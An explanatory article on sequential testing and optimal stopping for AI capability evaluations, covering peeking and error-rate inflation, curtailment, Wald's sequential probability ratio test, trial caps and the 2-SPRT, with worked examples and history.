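# Sequential testing and optimal stopping in AI capability evaluations

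## What does it mean to stop an AI evaluation early?

An AI capability evaluation measures what a model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Developers and government institutes use the scores to make decisions, such as whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Most evaluators choose the amount of testing before they start and read the score when the run is over. In a sequential test, they look at the results as they arrive and use a stopping rule, written beforehand, to decide after each result or batch whether to run more. Optimal stopping is the narrower problem of finding the best such rule once the evaluator has decided how to weigh additional trials against wrong verdicts.

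### The parts of an evaluation

A benchmark is a set of items, each of which is a question or task with a way of scoring the answer, such as pass or fail, a grade from 0 to 10, or a fraction between 0 and 1. One run of the model on one item is a trial. Language models generate text partly by chance, so a model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often run each item several times, and these runs are called repeats. The number of trials is the number of items multiplied by the number of repeats. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calculates that a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repeats takes one million calls to a single model.

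Repeats are grouped within items, items within tasks, and tasks within broader areas such as coding or biology. Ten repeats of one item measure the model's chance of solving that item but reveal very little about the rest of the benchmark. The "success rate", the long-run share of trials that the model would pass, is therefore meaningful only once the evaluator specifies the pool of trials. Some items also need more repeats than others. If a model fails one item every time and solves another about half the time, a handful of repeats is enough to measure the first success rate but not the second. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a post on the same work, notes that an evaluation with a preset size can waste its budget on what it has already measured precisely and run out before resolving the harder cases.

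Evaluators fix the number of trials in advance partly for convenience, because they can then budget for the trials and launch them all at once. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran their evaluations in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours. A rule that waits for each result before starting the next trial can't run trials in parallel. A fixed plan also puts every model through the same items the same number of times, which makes scores easier to compare. The other reason is statistical, as a small example shows.

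### A fixed-sample test

Suppose an evaluator must decide whether a model is good enough at exploiting software flaws to call for stronger safeguards. The decision changes at a success rate of 35%, called the decision threshold. No practical number of trials can tell a rate of 34.9% from one of 35.1%, so the evaluator leaves a margin on both sides. If the true rate is 20% or lower (p0), the verdict should be "not reached". If it is 50% or higher (p1), the verdict should be "reached". The test has to tell these two hypotheses apart. The range between 20% and 50% is the indifference region, where the evaluator accepts either verdict.

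Two errors are possible. A false alarm (type I error) is a verdict of "reached" when the rate is at or below p0, and its probability is alpha. A missed capability (type II error) is a verdict of "not reached" when the rate is at or above p1, and its probability is beta.

Now suppose an evaluator plans 20 trials, each on a different item drawn at random, and will give the verdict "reached" if the model passes at least 8. A model with a true rate of 20% has a 3.2% chance of passing 8 or more, and a model with a true rate of 50% has a 13.2% chance of passing 7 or fewer. These errors are rarer for models with rates below 20% or above 50%. If the evaluator lowers the bar to 7 passes, the chance of missing the capability falls to 5.8%, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 8.7%. With 20 trials, moving the bar lowers the chance of one error only by raising the chance of the other, so reducing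 both takes more trials.

This is a fixed-sample test, and its percentages apply only to it because they are calculated by sorting all the possible outcomes of exactly 20 trials by the verdict they lead to. An evaluator who checks the results after 10 trials and stops because they look convincing is running a different test, with error rates that nobody has calculated.

An evaluator can stop early without changing either error rate, though, if the remaining trials cannot change the verdict, which is the case after the eighth pass or the thirteenth failure. This rule needs about 15 trials on average if the true rate is 50% and about 16 if it is 20%. Sequential methods also stop when the remaining trials could still reverse the verdict but are unlikely to, and they include the calculation that holds alpha and beta to the levels the evaluator chose.

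### What an evaluator can stop

The smallest part of an evaluation that can stop early is the repeated runs of a single item. Optstop, the open-source tool that Pilditch describes, stops repeating an item once the interval around the model's estimated performance on it is narrow enough. It applies the same test to each task, skipping the remaining items once the estimate of the model's performance on that task is precise enough.

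*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, distinguishes deciding when to stop from choosing which item to run next, because a method can pick highly informative items and still have no rule for stopping. Methods that pick items also tend to need a bank of items whose difficulty is already known from earlier models' results, which new safety benchmarks seldom have.

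An evaluator can also stop testing a model altogether, which makes most sense when there are many candidates and some are plainly weak. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes how Flash-HELM does this. Flash-HELM is a cheaper procedure for HELM, a well-known suite of language-model tests. It runs inexpensive evaluations on every model and detailed ones only on the top candidates.

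The last unit is a single long attempt by an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts whether a run in progress will succeed, so that the evaluator can skip the rest. Its tests covered the coding and terminal benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and TerminalBench, as well as Toolathlon, each time using a predictor built without data from the agent under evaluation. The method used substantially fewer steps and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than full runs, and it largely preserved each agent's success rate and the order of the leaderboard.

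An evaluator who stops between trials has fewer results, all of them complete, whereas one who stops during a trial replaces its outcome with a guess, or with a failure if the rule is simply a cap on tokens. Such caps cut off the longest tasks first, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

### What the stopping rule is for

Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* opens with three situations that call for sequential methods. A manufacturer inspects batches of a product and wants to pass the good ones with little testing. A physician compares two drugs and wants to stop once one is convincingly better. A researcher wants to estimate households' weekly tobacco spending to within 10%, but cannot work out the sample size without knowing how much spending varies between households. The counterparts in AI evaluation are deciding whether a model meets a threshold, comparing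 two models, and estimating a score to a given precision.

Checking a model against a threshold, estimating its success rate and comparing it with another model can take very different amounts of testing. Suppose a model's true success rate is 90%. In the 20-trial example above, with its threshold of 35%, the verdict is certain after the eighth pass, which comes after about 9 trials on average. Estimating the rate to within 2.5 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence, takes about 550 independent trials. To have an 80% chance of telling this model from a rival at 88%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the evaluator needs roughly 3,800 independent trials of each model, though running both on the same items can reduce that number.

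A result from a test with one aim may be poor evidence for another. Eight passes in nine trials is enough to decide whether a model's pass rate is above or below 35%, but it is nearly useless as an estimate of that rate, since the 95% interval runs from about 52% to over 99%. Conversely, when only the decision matters, demanding a narrow interval wastes some 540 trials that could not have changed it.

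### From artillery shells to agents

Sequential analysis grew out of weapons testing in the Second World War. Armitage names a precursor from 1929, Dodge and Romig's scheme in which factory inspectors drew a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. The general theory came from the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which formed in 1942 around Allen Wallis and Jacob Wolfowitz, two former students of the statistician Harold Hotelling. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a historical study, illustrates the practice of the time with a lot of 50,000 artillery shells, from which an inspector tests 1,000 and rejects the lot if 5 fail. Everyone agreed that the inspector could stop at the fifth failure, but inspectors also felt entitled to stop sooner when a lot was obviously good or bad. The Navy wanted to know whether they were right and,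 if so, what rule they should follow.

Milton Friedman, then a young economist in the group, told the story through a different test. QuantEcon's lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes his account. The Navy was comparing two projectile designs in paired firings. The standard advice was to fire, say, 1,000 rounds and call design A superior if it won more than 53% of them, design B superior if A won less than 47%, and neither superior otherwise. A Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, objected to Wallis that this could be wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer might see within a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that there was no point in going on.

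Wallis and Friedman made some headway, decided that the problem might be beyond their mathematics, and took it to their colleague Abraham Wald. Wald was unenthusiastic, according to Wallis's memoir, which Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020) quotes. The next day he called to say that the idea was logical but that he expected sequential tests to be less powerful than existing ones. The day after that, he called again to say that such tests did exist, that they were more powerful, and that he could tell the others how to make them. Wald (1945), *Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses*, set out the theory in a statistics journal, and the US government's catalogue entry for the reprint is marked "No longer restricted".

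Medicine was the next obvious use for sequential testing, because a trial that continues after the answer is clear gives some patients the worse treatment. Armitage published a book on sequential medical trials in 1960, but the medical world paid the method little attention until the early 1980s. One limit he notes is delay, so nobody can run a sequential test of a policy whose effects take five years to appear. AI evaluation mostly avoids this problem because the slowest trials take hours, such as the 24-hour attempts in MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions.

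For some years, AI evaluators could also save money by shrinking the benchmark. The Hugging Face article reports that researchers could cut the computing cost of static question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best comparable reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Agent trials have also become expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or a little under two dollars a run. Hugging Face estimates that doing each run eight times instead of once would raise the cost to roughly $320,000. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software-engineering tasks that involve images, costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model that *EarlyEval* lists, and a development team may want dozens of passes.

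Time is also limited. AISI writes that the evaluations that draw out a model's full ability are getting longer, with some now needing hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. Pilditch writes that slow testing leaves developers less time to fix what the tests find. He also says that trials no longer needed for a settled question can be used to test the edge of a model's abilities or rare events, where uncertainty matters most for safety.

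A sequential test saves trials by waiting for results before running more, but Ling and colleagues warn that testing in stages can make an evaluation take longer even as it lowers the cost. Running trials in parallel batches and checking the results after each batch recovers much of the lost time but uses a few surplus trials. The savings also shrink as the question gets harder. Separating two models of nearly equal ability, for example, may take almost the whole benchmark under any sound stopping rule.

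## What goes wrong if an evaluator stops as soon as the results look clear?

An evaluator who stops as soon as the results look clear will be wrong more often than the test's stated error rate. Statisticians call this peeking, which means acting on interim results without correcting for the repeated checks. The extra errors come from how the evaluator chooses when to stop, so they can occur even if every trial is sound and every score is correct.

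### How repeated checks raise the error rate

Suppose two models are equally good, and an evaluator compares them with the usual significance test at the 5% level. The test divides the gap between their scores by its standard error, the typical size of gap that chance alone produces with that many trials. The evaluator declares a difference if the result, called z, is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the evaluator checks only once, at the end, they will wrongly declare a difference 5% of the time.

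Now suppose the evaluator also checks at the halfway point and stops there if z is over the line. That check alone produces a false alarm in 5% of evaluations. The rest continue to the end, where the final check produces false alarms in about another 3% of all evaluations, for a total of about 8%. The final check adds less than 5 percentage points because it reuses the data from the first, so many of the evaluations over the line at the end were already over it at halfway.

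The evaluator also stops only when z crosses the significance threshold. If z is 2.1 at halfway and the models are equally capable, z would fall to about 1.5 on average by the planned end, but an evaluator who stops at 2.1 never sees it fall. If z is 1.5 at halfway, the evaluator runs more trials, and z may then cross the threshold by chance.

In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how fast these errors build up. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the following figures for a two-sided test at the 5% level, repeated after each equal-sized batch of normally distributed data.

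| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Later simulations found similar false positive rates. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, reports 19% for ten looks at successive groups of 30 patients, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports 37.6% for 100 looks.

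False positives build up more slowly when the evaluator checks pass/fail results after every trial. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces Armitage's figures of 5.5% after 10 trials, 10.7% after 20, 17.1% after 50 and 22.7% after 100. A simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) came within a percentage point of each. The rates are lower because counts change in whole steps. A model with a true pass rate of 50% passes or fails all of its first five trials 6.25% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold, so no false positive can occur before the sixth trial. If the evaluator checks after each sizeable batch instead, the steps matter little and the table is the better guide.

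AI leaderboards show the same effect. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and examined the standings 200 times. Ranking methods designed for a single look, with a nominal error rate of 5%, produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

### Why unlimited looking always finds something

The last row of the table shows that an evaluator with no limit on the number of trials will eventually declare a difference between two equal models. The looks after 100 trials, 10,000 trials, 1,000,000 trials and so on are enough to explain why. At each of these looks, at least 99% of the data is new, so z is almost independent of its earlier values and has about a 5% chance of crossing the significance threshold, even if it has not crossed before. The chance that z stays within the threshold at all of the first m such looks is roughly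 0.95 to the power m, which is under 1% by the 90th look and keeps shrinking toward zero.

Ninety looks on that schedule would take an impractical number of trials. Adding looks in between raises the false alarm rate faster, but the rise is still slow, and even 1,000 evenly spaced looks produce a false alarm only about half the time. On a benchmark with a few hundred items, the rows for 5 to 100 looks matter more than the last row. The limit does rule out solving the problem with a stricter threshold that stays fixed forever. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that a test without a maximum length cannot use a constant threshold for significance.

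A false alarm is certain only if the true success rate exactly equals the rate being tested. If the evaluator tests whether a model's success rate exceeds 20% and the true rate is 10%, z drifts further below the significance threshold as trials accumulate, so most of the risk of a false alarm comes from the first few looks.

### Adding trials until a verdict appears

The earlier decision about stronger safeguards had limits of 20% for "not reached" and 50% for "reached". Suppose the plan is now 30 trials on different items, with a verdict of "reached" for 11 or more passes. If the evaluator checks the results only once, at the end, this test has a false-alarm rate of 2.6% and a missed-capability rate of 4.9%.

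However, the trials arrive in batches of five, and the evaluator checks the results after each batch. A count is alarming if a model with a 20% pass rate would score that high less than 5% of the time, which means at least 4 passes in 5 trials, 5 in 10, 7 in 15, 8 in 20, 9 in 25 or 11 in 30. It is reassuring if a model with a 50% pass rate would score that low less than 5% of the time, which means no passes in 5 trials, or at most 1 in 10, 3 in 15, 5 in 20, 7 in 25 or 10 in 30. Each of these thresholds would be reasonable if the evaluator checked only once. The error rates below come from applying the rule to every possible sequence of batch results.

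| When the evaluator stops | False alarms (true rate 20%) | Missed capabilities (true rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| After all 30 trials | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| At the first clear result of either kind | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Early only if the result is alarming | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Early only if the result is reassuring | 2.2% | 8.6% |

Stopping only on alarming results triples the rate of false alarms, because a harmless model has six chances to look dangerous by luck, and any one of them ends the test. Stopping only on reassuring results raises the share of capable models missed from 4.9% to 8.6%, while lowering the false-alarm rate by less than half a percentage point. Either habit can develop without any intent to mislead. A developer that hopes to release a model has a reason to run more trials after a worrying batch and to stop after a reassuring one, while a team whose job is to find dangerous capabilities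 has a reason to do the opposite.

Stopping at the first clear result of either kind takes only 12 or 13 trials on average instead of 30. Error rates of about 7% are quite good for that price: a fixed test of 13 trials with a bar of 5 passes gives 9.9% false alarms and 13.3% missed capabilities. So stopping early is a reasonable thing to want, and the mistake is to do it and then report 2.6% and 4.9%. (Bayesian statisticians dispute that the reason for stopping should affect how anyone reads the data, but the frequencies in the table hold either way.)

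### Forms that peeking takes in AI work

The simplest form of this mistake is to add repeats until an item or a score looks settled. In *CONSOL*, Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe an example from a related use of repeats, in which a system asks a model the same question up to 40 times and takes the most common answer. An earlier method stopped asking once one answer seemed to lead, and Lee and colleagues object that it ignored the errors that repeated checks introduce. Their own rule requires strong evidence to declare a leading answer, but it stops on weak evidence that there is none. This does little harm because the model's most common answer to such questions is usually wrong anyway. For an evaluator deciding on safeguards, stopping too soon is rarely so harmless in either direction.

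Evaluators also rerun configurations that failed. This is sensible when an agent trial breaks because, for example, a container crashed or a tool timed out. But investigating and rerunning only the failures inflates the measured success rate, because unlucky failures get another attempt but lucky passes don't. Suppose a model solves each item 20% of the time. If the evaluator reruns every failure once and keeps the better result, the apparent rate is 36%, which is above the decision threshold of 35%. With two reruns it is 49%. Rerunning only the passes that look suspicious lowers the measured rate instead. If the evaluator suspects and reruns every pass, a model that succeeds 50% of the time can appear to succeed only 25% of the time. Rerunning every trial affected by a fault, whether it passed or failed, avoids both errors. Some evaluators deliberately measure whether a model succeeds at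 least once in three attempts, which is legitimate, but that rate needs its own threshold.

A third form is ending a run when the score looks good. Khosravi and Huo write that leaderboard evaluators usually stop testing early when the ranking seems clear and extend it only when two models seem close. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that experimenters often see adding participants and testing again as a legitimate way to increase a study's power. Extending a test is legitimate if the plan allows for it and sets a stricter significance threshold at each look.

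It is hard to say how often AI evaluators check their results partway through and stop when they look clear, because published scores seldom come with a record of earlier checks. Medicine before it had firm rules on this may be a fair comparison. Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 teams had analysed their results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

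### Peeking and multiple testing

Testing 20 checkpoints, versions of a model saved at successive points in training, also creates more chances for error, but through multiple testing rather than peeking. Peeking means checking one set of results repeatedly as it grows, while multiple testing means running a separate test for each checkpoint or prompt, even if the evaluator looks at each only once.

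Suppose none of the 20 checkpoints has reached the threshold, and each gets its own independent test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. With 20 looks at a single model's accumulating data, the chance is 25%, because each look shares most of its data with the one before. Repeated looks therefore need a smaller correction. Ludbrook calculates that to keep the overall rate at 5%, ten independent tests need a significance level of about 0.5% each, while ten looks at accumulating data need about 1.1% each.

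*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues against the usual alarm about multiple testing. If an evaluator reports on each checkpoint separately, each claim rests on a single test and keeps its 5% error rate, and the 64% is not the error rate of any claim the evaluator made. The rate for a claim rises only if several tests feed into it. This seems right, so the wording of the claim matters a great deal. "Checkpoint 12 has reached the threshold" rests on one test if the evaluator would have reported on checkpoint 12 regardless, whereas "This training run produced a model that reached the threshold" rests on all 20. Tests of different prompts nearly always support the second kind of claim, because an evaluator who tries 20 prompts wants to learn about the model, not about a particular prompt.

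The false-positive rate grows less when the tests tend to raise false alarms on the same data. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) shows that an analyst who reports whichever of K valid tests gives a positive result can reach a false-positive rate of K times alpha, the rate allowed for each test. For 20 tests at 5%, that is 100%. This worst case requires that no two tests ever raise a false alarm on the same data. When an analyst had two strongly related tests and used the second if the first gave no positive result, the rate was 5.87%.

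An evaluator who checks results repeatedly and compares many models needs to correct for both. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) corrects for repeated looks when comparing two models, but leaves aside the correction for many comparisons. Its data come from a leaderboard of 206 models, which form 21,115 pairs. If all the models were equally good and each comparison had a 5% false-alarm rate, comparing every pair would produce more than 1,000 false differences on average.

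### Curtailment, the harmless way to stop early

Statisticians call the early stop in the 20-trial example curtailment. It needs no correction because the remaining trials cannot change the verdict. With the lower bar of 7 passes, testing can end at the 7th pass or the 14th failure.

Stopping a test early, or curtailment, preserves the verdict only if the evaluator fixed the bar and the number of trials beforehand and the remaining trials cannot change the result. Suppose the bar is 7 passes in 20 trials, and a model has 6 passes after 13. The evaluator feels sure of another pass, so they stop and report "reached". A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all seven remaining trials 21% of the time. Even when curtailment preserves the verdict, the pass rate at the moment of stopping is a biased estimate of the model's success rate.

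Curtailment saves more trials when a model succeeds than when it fails. A model that passes nearly every trial is finished after 7 or 8, but a model that fails every trial needs 14 before its result is settled. For a model nowhere near a dangerous capability, curtailment therefore saves at most 6 trials in 20. The evaluator who looked after every batch of five would have stopped after five straight failures. A model with a true success rate of 50% fails five trials in a row about 3% of the time. An evaluator could reasonably accept that risk after including it in the test's error rate beforehand.

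## How does Wald's sequential test decide when to stop?

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) keeps a running total of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than another. The evaluator updates the total after every trial and stops when the total crosses one of two limits set beforehand. Checking after every trial does not inflate the error rates, because the limits account for it.

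The earlier decision about stronger safeguards can serve as an example, with the threshold moved to 30%, p0 kept at 20% and p1 lowered to 40%. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of each type of error. Each trial uses a new item drawn at random, so every trial has the same chance of success and no trial affects another.

### Scoring each result

A model with a 40% success rate passes a trial twice as often as a model with a 20% rate and fails 0.75 times as often (60% / 80%). After s passes and f failures, the results are therefore 2<sup>s</sup> × 0.75<sup>f</sup> times as probable at 40% as at 20%. This number is the likelihood ratio.

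Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each result adds a fixed amount to the total:

- a pass adds ln(p1/p0) = ln 2 = 0.693
- a failure adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) = ln 0.75 = −0.288

The running total is the log-likelihood ratio. A pass moves it more than twice as far as a failure because passes are less common under both hypotheses, which makes each one stronger evidence.

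With both error rates at 5%, the limits are +2.944 and −2.944. Four straight passes bring the total to only 2.773, but a fifth brings it to 3.466 and ends the test with "reached". Eleven straight failures bring it to −3.165 and end the test with "not reached". A more typical run might go pass, fail, pass, pass, fail, pass, pass, fail, pass. After eight trials the total is 2.603, and the ninth takes it to 3.296, so the test ends with six passes and three failures.

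The order of the results matters only because it determines when the total first crosses a limit. The evaluator can therefore work out the stopping points before testing, then compare them with the number of passes.

| Passes so far | Stop with "reached" if this took at most | Stop with "not reached" if this took at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 11 trials |
| 1 | – | 14 trials |
| 2 | – | 18 trials |
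| 3 | – | 21 trials |
| 4 | – | 24 trials |
| 5 | 6 trials | 28 trials |
| 6 | 10 trials | 31 trials |
| 7 | 13 trials | 35 trials |
| 8 | 17 trials | 38 trials |
| 9 | 20 trials | 41 trials |
| 10 | 23 trials | 45 trials |

On a graph of passes against trials, these stopping points lie along two parallel lines about six passes apart. Testing continues while the number of passes stays between the lines, and because the lines never meet, the test has no built-in maximum length.

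### Why the limits hold both errors down

Wald set the upper limit at ln((1 − beta)/alpha) and the lower limit at ln(beta/(1 − alpha)). With alpha and beta both at 5%, the limits are ±ln 19, or about ±2.944.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a short proof that these limits work. Any sequence of results that ends at the upper limit, ln 19, is at least 19 times as probable at a 40% success rate as at 20%. Adding up the probabilities of all these sequences shows that a model at 40% is at least 19 times as likely to get the verdict "reached" as a model at 20%. The probability for the 40% model cannot be more than 1, so the false-alarm rate for the 20% model is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The same argument at the lower limit shows that the rate of missed capabilities is also at most 5.3%.

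Those bounds are slightly above the 5% the evaluator asked for. However, the two error rates cannot add up to more than 10%, so at most one of them can exceed 5%. An evaluator who needs a strict ceiling of 5% on each can use thresholds of ±ln 20, or ±2.996, instead.

The error rates are usually lower than planned, because the total tends to jump past a limit instead of landing on it. In the example, five straight passes bring the total to 3.466, past the limit of 2.944. Statisticians call this excess overshoot. Summing the probabilities of every sequence that ends the test gives a false-alarm rate of about 3.9% and a missed-capability rate of about 4.4%.

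The proof makes no assumption about how often the evaluator checks. If trials run in parallel batches of ten and the evaluator looks only after each batch, any sequence that ends the test has still crossed a limit, so the same bounds apply. (The likelihood ratio is also the simplest example of an e-process, a measure of evidence that remains valid whenever the evaluator stops.)

The limits depend only on the two error rates, according to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, while p0 and p1 determine how far each result moves the total. An evaluator who worries more about missing a capability than about a false alarm can set beta at 1% and alpha at 10%. The limits become +2.293 and −4.500, so "reached" takes four straight passes and "not reached" takes sixteen straight failures. Evaluators can also derive the limits from the cost of a wrong verdict and the cost of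 a trial.

### How many trials the test takes

The length of an SPRT depends on the results, so an evaluator can only plan for an average length, using Wald's identity. If every trial moves the total by the same amount on average, the average total at the end of the test equals the average number of trials multiplied by the average movement per trial.

This is obvious when the number of trials is fixed, but less so when that number depends on the results. It still holds because the evaluator decides whether to run trial 12 using only the first eleven results. The outcome of trial 12 cannot affect whether it takes place, so the trials that do take place are not a biased selection.

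If the model's true success rate is 40%, each trial adds 0.4 × 0.693 − 0.6 × 0.288 = 0.105 to the total on average. The total ends near +2.944 about 95% of the time and near −2.944 about 5% of the time, so its average final value is about 2.65. Dividing this by 0.105 gives an average of about 25 trials. If the true rate is 20%, the total falls by 0.092 per trial on average, and the same calculation gives about 29 trials.

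A fixed-sample test with the same two error rates needs about 54 trials, according to a standard approximation. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) found this approximation to be within 5% of the exact number.

The sequential test therefore saves about half the trials if the model's true pass rate equals one of the two rates being tested, and more if it lies outside them. The test takes 5 or 6 trials on average for a model that passes 90% of the time, and about 13 for one that passes 5% of the time. For a model that never passes, it takes 11 trials, whereas a fixed test of 54 trials that requires 16 passes would take 39, even if it stopped as soon as 16 passes became impossible.

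Stricter error rates lengthen the fixed test more than the sequential one. With both errors at 1%, the limits widen to ±4.595, and the sequential test takes about 43 trials on average if the true success rate is 40% and 49 if it is 20%. The fixed test takes 107.

Wald's formula leaves out overshoot, so its averages are slightly too low. In the main example, the exact averages are about 28 and 31 trials instead of 25 and 29. An evaluator planning many such tests should add roughly a tenth to the formula's result.

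### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that an SPRT that decides between two simple hypotheses needs no more trials on average than any other test, fixed-sample or sequential, whose two error rates are no higher. This holds whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong". Even a rule that is slower than Wald's test for models at 40% cannot finish sooner for models at 20%.

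The theorem has limits that matter for AI evaluation, though. It applies to simple hypotheses, meaning single exact values such as "the success rate is 20%". If the two hypotheses are 20% and 40%, it covers the average test length only when the true rate is one of those values. It also requires independent trials that all have the same distribution of results, so it would not apply to ten repeats of one item followed by ten of another. And it concerns only the average number of trials, so it does not limit how long an unlucky run may last or how long the evaluator waits for results.

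The comparison must also use the SPRT's actual error rates. TU Berlin states the theorem as though the test with Wald's limits were the shortest among all tests with errors up to the planned 5%. But that test's errors are 3.9% and 4.4% in the example, so a slightly looser test could stop a little sooner and still stay under 5%. Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, compared two SPRTs that test a success rate of 30% against 50%. With Wald's limits, the average length was 56.9 trials at the success rate where the test runs longest. Adjusting the limits to bring the actual errors close to 5% reduced this maximum to 50.8.

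### Models between the two rates

A real model is unlikely to have a success rate of exactly 20% or 40%, but the test still behaves well when the rate is below 20% or above 40%. For example, a model at 10% is less likely than a model at 20% to cause a false alarm, and its test ends sooner.

With an indifference region of 20% to 40%, the test returns "reached" about five times in six for a model at 35% and close to half the time for a model at 30%. This is acceptable if the evaluator chose the region honestly. The 20% rate should be the highest at which the evaluator would always accept having no extra safeguards, and the 40% rate the lowest at which extra safeguards are always right. If a model at 35% would be seriously dangerous without safeguards, the region is too wide.

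The test is slowest inside this region. At a success rate of about 29.3%, passes and failures cancel out on average, so the total doesn't drift towards either limit. Wald's identity then reduces to 0 = 0 and can't be used to find the average number of trials. A companion identity can, because it states that the average squared total at the end equals the average number of trials multiplied by the variance of the change in the total from a single trial. The squared total is about 2.944², or 8.67, and the variance is 0.199, which gives about 43 trials.

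The table below sets Wald's formula beside exact figures, which come from following every possible count of passes from one trial to the next.

| True success rate | Average trials, Wald's formula | Average trials, exact | Runs still going after 54 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 31 | 12% |
| 30% | 43 | 49 | 33% |
| 40% | 25 | 28 | 10% |

For a model with a 30% success rate, the SPRT saves a few trials on average, but one run in three takes more trials than the fixed-sample test, and about one in a hundred takes more than 190. The test runs longest on models for which the evaluator has said either verdict is acceptable.

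The problem is worse when the allowed error rates are low. Novikov and colleagues calculated exact lengths for a test of 20% against 30% when the true rate is in between. With both errors at 5%, the SPRT averaged 160 trials against 204 for the fixed test, but one run in a hundred took 627 or more. With both errors at 0.1%, the SPRT averaged 881 trials against the fixed test's 713. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* also states, more generally, that the SPRT can take longer on average than a fixed-sample test when the true value lies between the two hypotheses.

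Novikov and colleagues consider the average run length in this region of limited practical importance, since the verdict there is little better than chance, but they call the length of the worst runs "catastrophic". This emphasis seems right for AI evaluation. A few extra trials on average are manageable, but a benchmark has a limited number of items and may not have enough for a run that needs 600.

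### Capping the number of trials

Evaluators therefore usually truncate the SPRT by setting a maximum number of trials and forcing a verdict if the test gets that far. They usually choose "reached" if the total is above zero at that point and "not reached" if it is below.

Truncation raises both error rates because some runs that reach the cap would otherwise have gone on to the right verdict. TU Berlin advises that the effect is usually negligible if the cap is at least twice the average length, or about 56 trials in the example. A cap at 54, the length of the fixed-sample test, raises the false-alarm rate from 3.9% to 6.7% and the missed-capability rate from 4.4% to 5.9%. The effect is not negligible here, since both rates now exceed the planned 5%.

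Capping the test at 81 trials, one and a half times the fixed length, keeps the error rates at 4.6% and 4.8%. Only about 3% of runs reach the cap if the true rate is 20% or 40%. If the true rate is 30%, 17% of runs reach it, and the cap cuts the average length from 49 trials to about 43. An evaluator has little reason to rely on a rule of thumb when these figures can be calculated beforehand, since the calculation tracks only about six possible pass counts at each trial.

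A different design avoids the long runs. Finding the test with the shortest worst-case average length is called the Kiefer-Weiss problem, after the two statisticians who posed it in 1957. Gary Lorden's approximate solution, the 2-SPRT, picks a rate between p0 and p1 and runs two tests at once, one comparing this middle rate with p0 and the other comparing it with p1. The 2-SPRT stops as soon as either comparison gives strong evidence that the middle rate explains the results better, and it rules out the other rate in that comparison. A model whose true rate is near the middle one produces evidence against both p0 and p1, so its test cannot run long.

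Stepanov and Novikov simulated the 2-SPRT on normally distributed measurements, with 20,000 runs at each true value and error rates matched to the SPRT's. When the true value was halfway between the two hypotheses, the average length fell from 42.4 observations to 37.1 and the longest run from 384 to 77. When one of the hypotheses was exactly true, the average rose from about 24 to 27. That seems a good tradeoff for an evaluator who has a fixed budget and doesn't know where a model will fall. If the evaluator expects nearly all models to be far below the threshold, the plain SPRT with a cap is simpler and a little faster.

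### How the gap drives the length

The number of trials any test needs depends most on the gap between p0 and p1. A narrower gap makes each result weaker evidence, and the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many. The figures below use Wald's formula and the standard fixed-sample approximation, with both error rates set to 5%.

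| Rates to tell apart | Straight failures that end the test | Average trials at 20% | Average trials at the slowest rate | Fixed-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 7 | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| 20% and 40% | 11 | 29 | 43 | 54 |
| 20% and 30% | 23 | 103 | 160 | 199 |
| 20% and 25% | 46 | 378 | 602 | 751 |
| 20% and 22% | 117 | 2,220 | 3,590 | 4,480 |

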